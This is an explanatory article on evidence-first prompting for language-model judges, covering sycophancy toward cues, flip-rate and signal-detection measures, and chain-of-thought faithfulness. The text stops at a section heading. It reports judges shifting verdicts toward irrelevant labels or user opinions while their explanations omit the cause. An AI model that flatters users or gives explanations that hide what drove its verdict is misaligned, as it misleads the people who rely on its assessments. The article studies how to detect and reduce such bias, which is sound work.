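# Evidence-first prompting as a way to reduce bias in language-model judgements

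## What is evidence-first prompting?

Evidence-first prompting means telling a language model to cite specific evidence from the material it is judging before it gives a verdict. The evidence might be a sentence from a document, a line of code, or a test result, and a reader should be able to find it in the material. This is meant to base the verdict on the material and reduce the influence of other things in the prompt, such as the user's opinion or a note from an earlier reviewer.

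### Language models as judges

A judge is a language model that assesses something and returns a verdict, which may be a label, a score, a pass or fail, or a preference between two candidates. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (2025) traces the use of language models as judges to a 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues and lists later uses in dataset construction, medicine, law and finance. Model judges are appealing because people cannot read everything that needs assessing.

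Much of this work consists of evaluating other models. In a typical prompt, from *TrustJudge* (2025), the judge receives a question and two assistants' answers, writes a short comparison, and then decides whether A is better, B is better, or they tie. In code review, the judge reads code and grades a suspected design fault. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (Fahad, Asif and Tawhid, 2026) uses a four-step scale from "none" to "critical". A fact-checking judge receives a claim and a set of documents. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), it must choose one of four labels (supported, refuted, not enough evidence, conflicting evidence) and justify the choice from the documents.

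Judges also grade agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks with many steps. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) write in *Grounded but Not Immune* that the records of agents' runs are too numerous, long and complex for people to grade by hand. The judges in their experiments can also use tools to run code, query a database and inspect the files the agent left behind.

A judge's prompt often contains more than the material to be judged. A misleading cue is anything in the prompt that may shift the judge's verdict even though it is irrelevant to the right verdict or points away from it. *The Silent Judge* (2025) gives simple examples, such as a label that dates an answer to 2025 or 1950, or attributes it to a human, a language model or an unknown source. On LitBench, a set of creative-writing comparisons, GPT-4o chose the first of two responses 16 percentage points more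 often when that response was dated 2025 than when it was dated 1950. When the cue is the user's own view and the model shifts towards it, researchers call this sycophancy.

### Three requirements

Evidence-first prompting requires the judge to cite evidence before giving a verdict. A reader must be able to find that evidence in the material, and the verdict must follow from it.

The order matters because a language model writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it, so a citation that comes after the verdict cannot have influenced it.

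Requiring evidence to be locatable guards against invention, and a program can enforce this for quotations with a plain text search. In *Who Makes the Decision?*, Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited a system that flags suspicious cryptocurrency transactions and cites regulations in support. The system deletes any citation it cannot match to the regulatory text it retrieved, and it deleted at least one in 37 of 160 assessments. But a match does little to show that a citation is relevant. The researchers kept the facts of their test cases fixed and swapped the applicable clauses for clauses about a different kind of money laundering. Llama 3.1 70B then raised 138 flags. In 103 of them, it quoted an inapplicable clause word for word as the basis for the flag, and all of those quotations passed the text search.

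The evidence also has to lead to the verdict. The strictest way to ensure this is a fixed rule. A fact-verification prompt in *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tells the judge to break a claim into parts and mark each part as supported, refuted, mixed or insufficiently covered. The judge may call the whole claim supported only if every part that matters is supported and nothing that matters counts against it. A looser prompt tells the judge to base its verdict on the evidence. Without some check on the step from evidence to verdict, the two can contradict each other. *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for judges of agents' work, documents a run in which the agent was supposed to rename a file to `answer.html`. The judge looked for the file, found that it did not exist, and wrote that the agent had not created it. The recorded verdict was still a pass, which would have misled anyone who read only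 the verdict. *AJ-Bench* suggests that the cause may have been an exhausted output budget or a parsing error.

### An example

A "code smell" is a sign of poor design in a program that otherwise works. One example is a God class, which is a class with too many responsibilities. Suppose a user submits the following Python class and says it is "clearly a God class".

```python
class Invoice:
    def __init__(self, lines):
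        self.lines = lines

    def total(self):
        return sum(line.price * line.quantity for line in self.lines)

    def is_empty(self):
        return len(self.lines) == 0
```

The user is wrong. The class stores one thing, a list of invoice lines, and both of its methods answer a simple question about that list. A plain prompt might read:

```text
This is clearly a God class. Rate the God-class smell in the code
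below as none, minor, major or critical, and give a short reason.
```

[the Invoice class]
```

An evidence-first prompt for the same item could be:

```text
This is clearly a God class. Rate the God-class smell in the code
below as none, minor, major or critical. Work in this order.

1. For each sign, copy the lines of code that show it. If no line
   shows it, write "not found".
   a. The class does several unrelated jobs.
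   b. The class depends on many other classes.
   c. The class has long methods.
2. Count the signs for which you copied at least one line.
3. Rate by the count alone: 0 = none, 1 = minor, 2 = major,
   3 = critical.

[the Invoice class]
```

Both prompts contain the user's false claim. They are invented but follow the general pattern of the pair that Fahad and colleagues tested. The users in that experiment make the opposite mistake and insist that the code is clean.

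With the plain prompt, a sycophantic judge can answer "major" and give the plausible-sounding reason that the class mixes storage, calculation and validation. The prompt doesn't require it to show where this happens. With the evidence-first prompt, the correct answer is "not found" three times, a count of zero and a rating of "none". To agree with the user, the judge would have to copy a line that shows one of the signs, and a reviewer could check that line.

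The protection is incomplete because a judge can still copy a genuine line that doesn't fit the sign, which is a smaller version of the cryptocurrency problem. For example, the `total` method reads `line.price` and `line.quantity`, which belong to another object, so a judge could quote that line under sign b. The line shows a dependence on only one other class, and the sign requires many, but the count would still go up to one and the rating to "minor".

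The rule also determines the judge's answer when it finds nothing. Here that answer is "none", which contradicts the user. If the user had claimed that a real God class was clean, the same rule would have worked in the user's favour, because a judge that searched carelessly and copied nothing would also answer "none".

### What separates it from similar methods

Chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. In the example, the numbered steps would be replaced with something like "think step by step before you rate", and the model's reasons would not need to point to any line of the class. The *TrustJudge* prompt similarly requires an explanation before the verdict, but no quotations. Fahad and colleagues object that such reasoning is not always grounded in anything verifiable in the input. Evidence-first prompting can be seen as chain of thought that must also refer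 to specific parts of the input that a reader can check.

An explanation after the verdict is weaker still. The plain prompt above is likely to produce one, and it was also the baseline for judges comparing two summaries in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026). The risk is that the model rationalises, giving reasons that support the verdict but did not produce it. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that judges often changed their verdicts when irrelevant labels changed, but did not acknowledge the labels in their explanations. A sensible explanation is therefore poor evidence of what led to the verdict.

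A guard instruction warns the judge that stated opinions or earlier verdicts may be wrong and tells it to decide for itself. It does not ask for citations, whereas an evidence-first prompt does and need not mention these cues. Brown and colleagues tested a guard instruction and an evidence-first checklist as separate treatments, but in practice people combine the two approaches. The evidence-first prompt of Fahad and colleagues opens with a warning to treat the user's statement as "an unverified external claim", so its results cannot separate the effect of the evidence from that of the warning.

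Cue removal deletes the cue from the input, so in the example the judge would never see the sentence "This is clearly a God class". Tapwal and colleagues include a condition in which the summaries carry no source labels, and Chaughule and colleagues tried a version of their system that hides the risk score from the judge. To remove a cue, someone has to know beforehand which part of the input it is. Evidence-first prompting leaves the cue in place and is meant to reduce its influence on the judgement.

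### Four design choices

Evidence-first prompts vary considerably in strength. At the light end, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, told models verifying claims to identify the relevant sentences before choosing a label. Evidence-Guided Debiasing Prompting, from Fahad and colleagues, has the judge work through a checklist of signs in the code and derive the severity from what it finds. The cite-evidence checklist of Brown and colleagues has the judge work out a task's acceptance criteria, cite something it observed for each one, and pass the agent's work only if every criterion has such support. Proof-Before-Preference, from Tapwal and colleagues, collects notes with quoted passages and locks them before allowing scores and a ranking.

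| Version | What the judge must cite | Evidence lock | Where the verdict comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence-first instruction (Kim and colleagues) | Sentence numbers | No | Same reply, ahead of the sentence numbers |
| Evidence-Guided Debiasing Prompting (Fahad and colleagues) | Signs from a checklist | No | Same reply, by a counting rule |
| Cite-evidence checklist (Brown and colleagues) | An observed artifact for each criterion | No | Same run, by an all-or-nothing rule |
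| Proof-Before-Preference (Tapwal and colleagues) | Exact passages for each criterion | Yes | A later turn |

The smallest possible change to a prompt is to the order only, asking the model to look for evidence and then decide. This instruction does not guarantee that the answer comes out in that order. Kim and colleagues used one answer format for all their prompts, with the label before the sentence numbers, and a standing instruction not to explain the reasoning. The model therefore gives its verdict before it cites anything, and the reply doesn't show whether it looked at the evidence first. Strictly speaking, the prompt fails the method's first requirement, although the researchers call it evidence-first.

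Asking a judge to quote its evidence makes its work easier to check. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) includes a prompt for auditing medical answers in which only verbatim quotations from a clinical guideline can support a claim. But quotation does not suit every task. When an agent has moved files or changed a database, the useful evidence is the state of the files or the result of a query. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) addresses this by specifying a type of evidence for each item on a scoring checklist and setting rules for how a citation must connect to the text.

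Under an evidence lock, the judge may not change its notes after writing them and must base its verdict on them alone. In the God-class example, a judge that had written "not found" three times could not settle on "major" and then go back for a line to support it. Within a single reply, the lock is only an instruction, which the model might not follow. A program can enforce the lock more firmly by storing the notes and checking the verdict against them. The scoring system in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* uses a different lock, which freezes the rubric and checklist so that every text is judged by the same criteria. This does not by itself stop a judge from choosing its evidence to fit a conclusion.

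The last choice is whether to ask for the verdict in a separate call, made after the model has gathered the evidence. Fahad and colleagues describe an earlier framework with a similar split, Evidence-to-Generate, which extracts evidence from a text and then generates an answer from it. How much the split limits a cue's influence depends on what the new request contains. If it contains only the notes, the cue can affect the verdict only by influencing the notes. If it continues the old conversation, the cue is still in the judge's context when it decides. The printed template for Proof-Before-Preference keeps a source label beside each summary, so the label can influence scoring as well as evidence gathering.

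## How is reliance on a misleading cue measured?

In the basic experiment, a judge assesses the same item twice, once with the cue and once without it. The rest of the prompt stays the same, including the order of the material and the answer format. If the verdicts differ more than they would by chance, the cue caused the difference.

### Isolating the cue

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, used this design to study language models that look for security vulnerabilities in code. They kept the code fixed and varied a sentence or two of context. They attributed the code to a principal security engineer in one version and to a newly hired junior developer in another. In other versions, they told the model that an automated analysis had marked the code "safe" or "vulnerable". They also used a neutral prompt that only asked for a review.

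The neutral prompt is needed to measure each cue's effect separately, because comparing two opposite cues shows only the difference between them. Mistral Small 3 detected a share of the vulnerabilities that was 23.5 percentage points higher under the junior developer's name than under the engineer's. Most of that gap came from the engineer's name, which lowered detection by 17.5 points compared with the neutral prompt, while the junior developer's name raised it by 6.

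A judge can also change its verdict when the prompt stays the same. Part of this variation comes from temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini's flip rate across repeated runs was 13.9% at temperature 1 and 7.9% at temperature 0. The rest probably comes from how providers run the models, for example from tiny rounding differences. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared 50 pairs of answers ten times each at temperature 0, with an average flip rate of 6.4%. It gave the same verdict every time on 40 pairs and had a flip rate of 32.2% on the other ten. *Jagged Judges* (2026) reports flip rates of 2–9% for frontier judges.

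Because a judge can change its verdicts between identical runs, an experiment needs repeat runs without the cue as a control. Suppose a judge changes 7% of its verdicts between two runs without the cue, and 22% between a run without the cue and a run with it. The cue then accounts for roughly 15 percentage points. This figure is approximate because some of the verdicts that changed with the cue might have changed anyway.

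If a judge almost always gives the same verdict when asked again, even a handful of changed verdicts will be statistically significant, and nearly every cue will count as a bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) therefore requires the effect to exceed a margin. The choice of margin greatly affects the result. GPT-4o counts as biased in 7 of 12 tests with a margin of 0.02, but in only 2 with a margin of 0.10.

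### Flip rates

The flip rate is the share of all items whose verdict changes when the experimenter adds the cue. It counts harmful and helpful changes alike, so it helps to measure them separately. The harmful flip rate is the share of originally right verdicts that become wrong, and the helpful flip rate is the share of originally wrong verdicts that become right.

Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 items right without the cue. Adding the cue makes 16 of those 80 verdicts wrong and corrects 6 of the other 20.

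| | Right with cue | Wrong with cue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without cue | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Wrong without cue | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The flip rate is 22 out of 100, or 22%. The harmful rate is 16 out of 80, or 20%, and the helpful rate is 6 out of 20, or 30%. Accuracy falls from 80% to 70%. The helpful rate is higher than the harmful rate even though the cue did more harm than good, because far fewer verdicts were wrong to begin with.

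Accuracy alone would miss much of this. In 100 judgements, ten harmful flips and no helpful ones would also lower accuracy by ten points, but the flip rate would be only 10%. If the judge has more than two labels to choose from, a cue can move it from one wrong label to another, a flip that is neither harmful nor helpful.

Shahriar and colleagues used McNemar's exact test on their paired verdicts to check whether flips in one direction outnumbered flips in the other by more than chance would produce. In the example, 16 flips against 6 give a p-value of about 0.05, the usual threshold. A ten-point fall in accuracy over 100 items is therefore borderline evidence, and experiments on cues often use samples of about that size.

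A judge can have a low flip rate and still be inaccurate. One that calls every piece of code safe never flips, whatever the cue, but it misses every vulnerability. Similarly, an evidence-first prompt with a default answer of "none" could cut the flip rate simply by producing that answer more often. The flip rate should therefore be reported alongside accuracy, preferably with separate accuracy figures for faulty and sound items.

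Even a flip to the correct verdict may not reflect better judgement. When Shahriar and colleagues attributed code to the security engineer, GPT-5.2 became more likely to flag it as vulnerable, and it correctly flagged nine vulnerable samples that it had passed under both the neutral prompt and the junior developer's name. A score based on verdicts alone would count all nine as improvements, but GPT-5.2 identified the real vulnerability in only two, was partly right in another two, and named the wrong problem in the other five. In one case, certain input could crash the program, but GPT-5.2 instead reported a memory error that did not exist.

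Researchers have also developed measures for particular settings, including label-anchoring metrics for comparisons of summaries and a direction-aware measure of deference.

### Discrimination and willingness to flag

A cue can make a judge worse at telling faulty items from sound ones, or it can change how much evidence of a fault the judge needs before flagging an item. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a paper about language models that oversee other systems' recommendations, uses signal detection theory to separate these effects. The first is a change in sensitivity (d'), and the second is a change in the criterion (c).

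Both come from two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of faulty items that the judge flags. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound items that it flags. The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.31) is about −0.5. Then:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A d' of zero means that the judge flags faulty and sound items at the same rate, so its verdicts don't help distinguish them. A negative c means that the judge leans towards flagging items, and a positive c means that it leans against flagging them.

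Suppose a judge flags 84% of faulty code and 50% of sound code, giving a d' of about 1.0 and a c of about −0.5. The experimenter then adds a note calling the code "safe", and the rates fall to 69% and 31%. The z-scores of these rates are about 0.5 and −0.5, so d' is still about 1.0, while c has risen to 0. The judge distinguishes faulty code from sound code as well as before but is less likely to flag either.

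With 100 faulty and 100 sound items, the judge would catch 15 fewer faults and raise 19 fewer false alarms. Accuracy would rise only from 67% to 69%, even though at least 34 of the 200 verdicts would change. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to miss a vulnerability than to raise a false alarm.

The sign of c depends on which verdict counts as "yes". *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) applies the same measures to 14 judges but counts accepting an answer as "yes", so a positive c there means reluctance to accept.

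Shahriar and colleagues did not calculate d' and c, but they had the rates needed to do so. They tested eight models on 435 vulnerable C and C++ samples and 435 benign counterparts. They used three kinds of cue (the author, an earlier verdict and the framing of the task) with two wordings of each, which made 48 comparisons. In almost all of them, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate moved together. For every 10 points a cue added to the hit rate, it added about 9.9 points to the false-alarm rate, and the correlation between the two changes was 0.965.

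Applying the formulas to their results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows the same pattern:

| Context | Vulnerable code flagged | Benign code flagged | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 73% | 63% | 0.27 | −0.48 |
| Earlier verdict: safe | 61% | 51% | 0.25 | −0.16 |
| Earlier verdict: vulnerable | 89% | 84% | 0.26 | −1.11 |

The model's ability to discriminate hardly changes, while its willingness to flag changes a great deal.

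In these figures, false alarms rose almost as much as correct detections. This bears on the objection that such context is not "misleading", because an earlier warning is some evidence of a fault and a sensible reviewer might respond by looking more closely. Shahriar and colleagues reply that a closer look at benign code should find nothing, so false alarms should not rise.

However, the models could barely tell vulnerable samples from benign ones even without a cue. LLaMA 4 Maverick flagged 91.3% of the vulnerable samples and 90.8% of the benign ones, and Mistral Small 3 flagged slightly more benign samples than vulnerable ones. A judge that is close to guessing has almost no discrimination to lose, and anything that makes it flag more will raise both rates together. The experiment therefore can't show whether a cue would make a more capable judge worse at telling the two apart.

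### How large are the effects without a defence?

Shahriar and colleagues measured reliance by taking the difference in hit rate between two opposite cues and dividing it by the hit rate under the neutral prompt. The average was 33.2% for the framing of the task, 23.5% for an earlier verdict and 18.4% for the author. Dividing by the neutral hit rate makes a model look more susceptible when that rate is low. The framing figure also includes a comparison between asking a model to verify compliance with coding guidelines and asking it to identify violations. Those are arguably different tasks, so a difference in verdicts is less clearly a bias.

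*The Silent Judge* and *The Judge Who Never Admits* measure reliance on a cue with the verdict shift rate. In both, a judge chooses the better of two responses that carry contrasting labels, then chooses again with the labels swapped. Both papers define the rate as the share of verdicts that flip, but they calculate it as the difference in how often the judge picks the first response under the two arrangements. Flips in opposite directions cancel out in this calculation, so the true flip rate may be higher.

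A net figure can hide changes in individual judgements. In the vulnerability experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had nearly the same hit rate under the engineer's name as under the junior developer's, but it caught 15 vulnerabilities only under the engineer's name and 12 only under the junior developer's. Shahriar and colleagues interpret this as two opposing effects of similar size. The changes could also be due to chance, since those 27 are about 6% of the 435 vulnerable samples, which is within the range that other judges show on identical input.

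*The Silent Judge* tests GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 100 pairs from LitBench and 100 from ELI5, a collection of plain-language answers to questions. The largest shift was 30 points, for GPT-4o on ELI5. It chose the first answer 72% of the time when that answer was dated 2025 and the second 1950, and 42% of the time when the dates were reversed. With the same dates, Gemini shifted by 16 points on ELI5 and 4 on LitBench. Gemini's largest shift was 22 points, on LitBench, where it favoured stories labelled "human" over those labelled "language model".

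The date is a debatable example of an irrelevant cue. An answer from 1950 might be out of date, so a judge that can't verify the facts has some reason to prefer the newer one. It has much less reason to prefer a newer short story.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* extends the experiment to six judges and adds labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. It also reports an acknowledgement rate, which is the share of the judges' explanations that mention the label. These are the results on LitBench for two of the stronger cues:

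| Judge | Shift towards "2025" (points) | Date acknowledged | Shift towards "educated" (points) | Education acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

Gender labels had little effect, with shifts between −6 and +4 points, and ethnicity labels had small effects in both directions. A judge that is easily influenced by one label may therefore ignore another, so testing a single cue provides little evidence of how the judge responds to other cues.

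The acknowledgement rate is hard to interpret. In *The Silent Judge* it was zero throughout. On ELI5 in the larger study, Qwen3 mentioned the date in 57% of its explanations and still shifted by 32 points, so mentioning the date did not prevent the shift. Qwen3 also mentioned ethnicity in 46% of its explanations but shifted by only 3 points, so a mention does not prove that the label affected the choice. The prompts also asked for only a brief reason, which left little room to discuss the labels.

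Neither study reports repeat runs. Chance can't plausibly explain a shift of 74 points in 100 pairs, but it might well explain a shift of 4 points.

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, found much smaller effects. They asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate the logic of news comments on a five-point scale, and repeated each evaluation three times. Some comments contained a logical fallacy. The prompt attributed the comments to a human, an AI or one of two human-AI mixtures, or gave no source. After correction for multiple comparisons, no two labels produced significantly different ratings from any model.

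The 505 people in the same study were much more susceptible to the labels than GPT-5.2. With an AI label, they rated fallacious comments 1.28 points below sound ones. With a human label, the gap shrank to 0.42 points, because they rated the fallacious comments more leniently while their ratings of sound comments hardly changed. The human label therefore made them worse at telling fallacious comments from sound ones, whereas the effect in the vulnerability experiment was an overall shift in judgements. For GPT-5.2, the gap stayed between 0.65 and 0.80 points under every label.

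The source label had some effect on the models' ratings. All three models rated sound comments lowest on average under the AI label, 0.2 to 0.3 points lower than under the human label. Nahar and colleagues report average ratings rather than flips, so changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

The design may explain much of the contrast with the two "Judge" papers. A judge that rates one comment sees one label, while a judge that compares two responses sees contrasting labels and must choose one response. A slight bias that would move a rating by a fraction of a point can decide a close comparison. The logic of a short comment may also give the judge more to base its judgement on than the merits of two stories. Nahar and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to source labels depends on the task and the model.

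Another possible explanation is recent progress in reasoning, but newer models are not reliably less biased. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, the median language-model judge from 2026 changed 9.7 more verdicts per 100 than expected by chance, averaged over twelve bias tests, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o.

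## Why might citing evidence first reduce bias, and where can it fail?

The case for evidence-first prompting has four premises:

1. A language model writes from left to right, so later text depends on earlier text.
2. A verdict that comes first invites reasons made to fit it.
3. Evidence that comes first gives the verdict something to depend on besides the cue.
4. A reader or a program can check a quotation against the material.

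Together they make the evidence more likely to affect the verdict, but they don't guarantee it. A misleading cue can still influence both the evidence the judge cites and its conclusion.

### The four premises

Putting a citation before the verdict lets it influence the verdict but doesn't ensure that it will. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, point out that reasoning can come before an answer without causing it. The order of the visible reply may also differ from the order in which the model worked, because many recent models write a long chain of thought before they reply. Such a model can reach a verdict in its chain of thought and then open its reply with quotations that support it.

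When a model gives its verdict first, the verdict often shapes the reasons that follow. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) tests this on fact verification with a diffusion language model, which fills in a text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The researchers fixed a wrong verdict in place and had the model write a justification around it. The justification contradicted the verdict and supported the right answer in 44% of cases, but not in the other 56%.

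The same model's verdicts also depended strongly on the quality of its justifications, which supports the third premise. This was true even though the model settled on a verdict within the first few passes, so a model can reach a verdict early and still use the justification it has written.

*Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* provides similar evidence from five small models. The models answered questions about people from different social groups, and some questions didn't include enough information to answer them. Adding unbiased reasoning to the prompt generally made the answers less biased, and adding biased reasoning made them more biased. A model's own reasoning helped more than reasoning from a different model. Some of the effect may come from models copying answers stated in the reasoning.

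A quotation check guards against invented evidence. But if the material contains passages on both sides, the judge can quote only those that favour one side, and the check won't prevent this.

### Two routes for the cue

Let X be the text, C the cue, E the evidence the judge cites and V the verdict. For any judge that cites evidence before giving its verdict, the probability of a verdict is:

P(V | X, C) = Σ P(E | X, C) · P(V | E, X, C)

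The sum runs over every set of evidence the judge might cite. This is the law of total probability, so it requires no assumption about how the model works. The cue appears in both factors because it can change which evidence the judge cites (the selection route) and what verdict the judge reaches from the same evidence (the weighing route).

Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, split chain of thought in a similar way, with the model's prior belief about the answer in place of the cue and its written reasoning in place of the evidence.

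To see how selection alone can bias a judge, suppose it must quote one passage before deciding whether to flag an item. Without the cue, it quotes a passage that confirms the fault half the time and one that counts against the fault half the time. It flags the item with probability 0.8 after a confirming quotation and 0.2 after a disconfirming one. The overall probability of a flag is:

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50

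The cue then raises the chance of a confirming quotation from 0.5 to 0.7, while the judge weighs each quotation exactly as before:

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

The cue has raised the flagging rate by 12 percentage points. Every quotation is genuine, and every verdict follows from its quotation as well as it did without the cue, so a reviewer who checked the replies one at a time would find nothing wrong.

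The increase equals the change in selection multiplied by the difference the evidence makes to the verdict, or 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.2). A stricter link between evidence and verdict therefore makes biased selection more harmful. If the judge always flagged after a confirming quotation and never after a disconfirming one, the flagging rate would rise from 0.50 to 0.70. A counting rule like the one in the God-class example creates this kind of link, so it stops the judge from overriding its evidence but passes on any bias in how the judge chose that evidence.

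Weighing can produce the same total. Suppose the cue leaves the choice of quotations alone but raises the probability of a flag to 0.9 after a confirming quotation and 0.34 after a disconfirming one. The flagging rate is again 0.62. The flip rate can't separate the two cases, but an experimenter could do so by making the judge gather evidence in one call and decide in another, with the cue in either, both or neither:

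| | Cue absent when the judge decides | Cue present when the judge decides |
|---|---|---|
| Cue absent when the judge gathers evidence | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Cue present when the judge gathers evidence | 0.62 | 0.73 |

Tapwal and colleagues define the goal as cue invariance. For the verdict, this means that P(V | X, C) = P(V | X), so adding or changing the cue doesn't change the probability of any verdict. They apply a similar condition to measurable features of the explanation. Closing both routes guarantees an invariant verdict, but the verdict can also be invariant by accident, if the cue's effects through the two routes cancel out or if the judge gives every item the same verdict. They therefore treat cue invariance as necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations.

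### Which designs close which route?

When the judge gathers evidence and gives its verdict in one reply, the cue is in view throughout and both routes are open. The main design choices change this as follows:

| Design | Can the cue affect the choice of evidence? | Can the cue affect the weighing? |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence, then verdict, in one reply | Yes | Yes |
| The same, with a guard instruction | Yes, perhaps less | Yes, perhaps less |
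| Evidence lock within one conversation | Yes | Yes, but the judge may not rewrite its notes |
| Program applies a fixed rule to the notes | Yes | No |
| Separate verdict call that receives only the notes | Yes | Only through what the notes contain |
| Cue removal before the judge gathers evidence | No | No |

Locking the evidence notes before scoring can't correct bias that a cue, such as a source label, has already introduced into them. If the cue stays visible, it can also still affect how the judge weighs the notes. The equations in Proof-Before-Preference make each score depend only on the locked notes, but they don't cover the case where the judge can still see the source labels.

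The cue doesn't affect how a program counts entries in the notes. However, someone has to decide whether a line of code shows that a class "does several unrelated jobs", and if the judge decides this while writing its notes, the cue can affect the decision.

A guard instruction directs the judge to ignore a cue that remains in its input, whereas a cue-free verdict call leaves the cue out. Whether the instruction works depends on how the model responds to it, which may vary with the cue and the wording, and the judge might even overcorrect. Leaving the cue out prevents it from directly affecting the weighing, however the model behaves.

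The notes can still contain the cue, for example if the judge writes "as the user says, this class is clean". Conclusions in the notes are a particular risk. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that small models reading a finished chain of reasoning mostly followed its stated answer instead of working through the steps again. Notes for a separate verdict call should therefore contain passages and their locations, with no verdict and no remarks about who holds which view.

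Researchers separated gathering evidence from deciding before the approach was used in language-model judges. Lanham and colleagues describe work by Creswell and colleagues in which a model selects statements from a text, then draws inferences from them in a separate context window. Lanham and colleagues caution that a model may still rationalise under such methods. A model that already leans towards an answer can select statements that fit it. If a separate model call makes the judgement from the selected evidence alone, it may also be less accurate when that evidence omits something important.

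Biased selection of evidence is harder to prevent without removing the cue. A prompt can require the strongest passage on each side, or an entry for every item on a fixed checklist. Either rule makes it harder to cite only one side, but the judge can still choose a weak passage for the side it is biased against. A judge that gathers evidence with tools has even more freedom, because it also chooses what to test, and it may give the results too much weight. Having the judge gather evidence before it sees the cue would stop the cue from affecting selection, but this is possible only when the cue is separate from the material. For example, a code comment that calls the code "safe" can't be withheld this way because it is part of the text under review.

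### Do the written reasons decide the answer?

The argument for citing evidence first depends on the model using what it has written, which research on chain of thought has tested since 2023. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models worked examples that biased them towards certain answers. As Lanham and colleagues summarise, the answers followed the bias, while the written reasoning gave a different explanation and never mentioned the biasing examples. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) write that the same models interpreted evidence selectively to reach conclusions that seemed predetermined.

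Lanham and colleagues measured how much a model's answers depend on its reasoning by interfering with that reasoning. They tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks. In one experiment, they cut off the reasoning after each sentence and asked for an answer. In another, they replaced a sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue from there before answering. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on the part that was cut or replaced.

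The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems. Accuracy without reasoning was 82% to 96% on the science questions and only 28% on AQuA. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model may rely more on its reasoning when it can't do the task without it. Consistent with this, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the larger model did on seven of the eight tasks.

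For judges, this implies that evidence notes may have the least influence on items that seem easy to the model. That is harmless if the model's immediate answer is right, but a serious weakness if the cue made that answer seem obvious.

Tests that corrupt the reasoning also have a flaw. In Lanham and colleagues' printed example, the altered reasoning ends by naming a new answer, and the model then gives that answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* suggests that such a model may be copying the stated conclusion. The same paper avoids this problem by stopping small Qwen models after each step of a mathematics problem and asking for the answer immediately. The models could hardly ever answer early on, and their accuracy improved as they worked through the steps. Writing out the reasoning therefore helped the models solve those problems, even though they tended to skip over the steps when reading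 a finished chain.

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) compares ordinary chain of thought with methods that break a question into smaller ones. Corrupting the reasoning changed the answer much more often with these methods, so the model was relying more on its reasoning. A checklist that asks for evidence on one point at a time might have a similar benefit, but the experiment did not test that.

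### Is the answer already there before the reasoning?

Researchers can also use a probe, a simple classifier that predicts something from the model's internal activations. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a version for yes-or-no questions. The method takes the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model starts to reason, and averages them separately for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and "no". The difference between the two averages defines a direction. If the position of new questions along that direction predicts the model's answers, the activations contained some information about each answer before the model wrote any reasoning.

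Probes have detected a model's answer before its written reasoning revealed it in some settings but not in others. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports cases in which a probe could read a confident answer from the activations while the model was still writing reasoning that did not disclose it. By contrast, *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes a reasoning task on which a probe applied before the reasoning began found the final answer no more often than chance (0.178 accuracy, against 0.180 for chance). That analysis includes only correct answers, and a different probe might have found a signal. The paper also warns that failing to find the answer beforehand does not prove that the model needed to write the reasoning.

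*Why2Speak* (2026) uses a probe to track a model's decision to act or abstain as it reasons. Through the first three-quarters of the reasoning, the probe's AUROC (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) was between 0.64 and 0.68, little better than the 0.631 of a classifier that saw only the text. It then rose to 0.976 at the end. This may mean that the decision forms late, but, as *Why2Speak* acknowledges, the probe may simply be detecting a conclusion that the model has just written.

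These findings suggest that a judge may already have a verdict before it starts citing evidence. They don't show that written reasons generally have no effect on the verdict, or that they generally determine it.

### How reasons come to fit an answer

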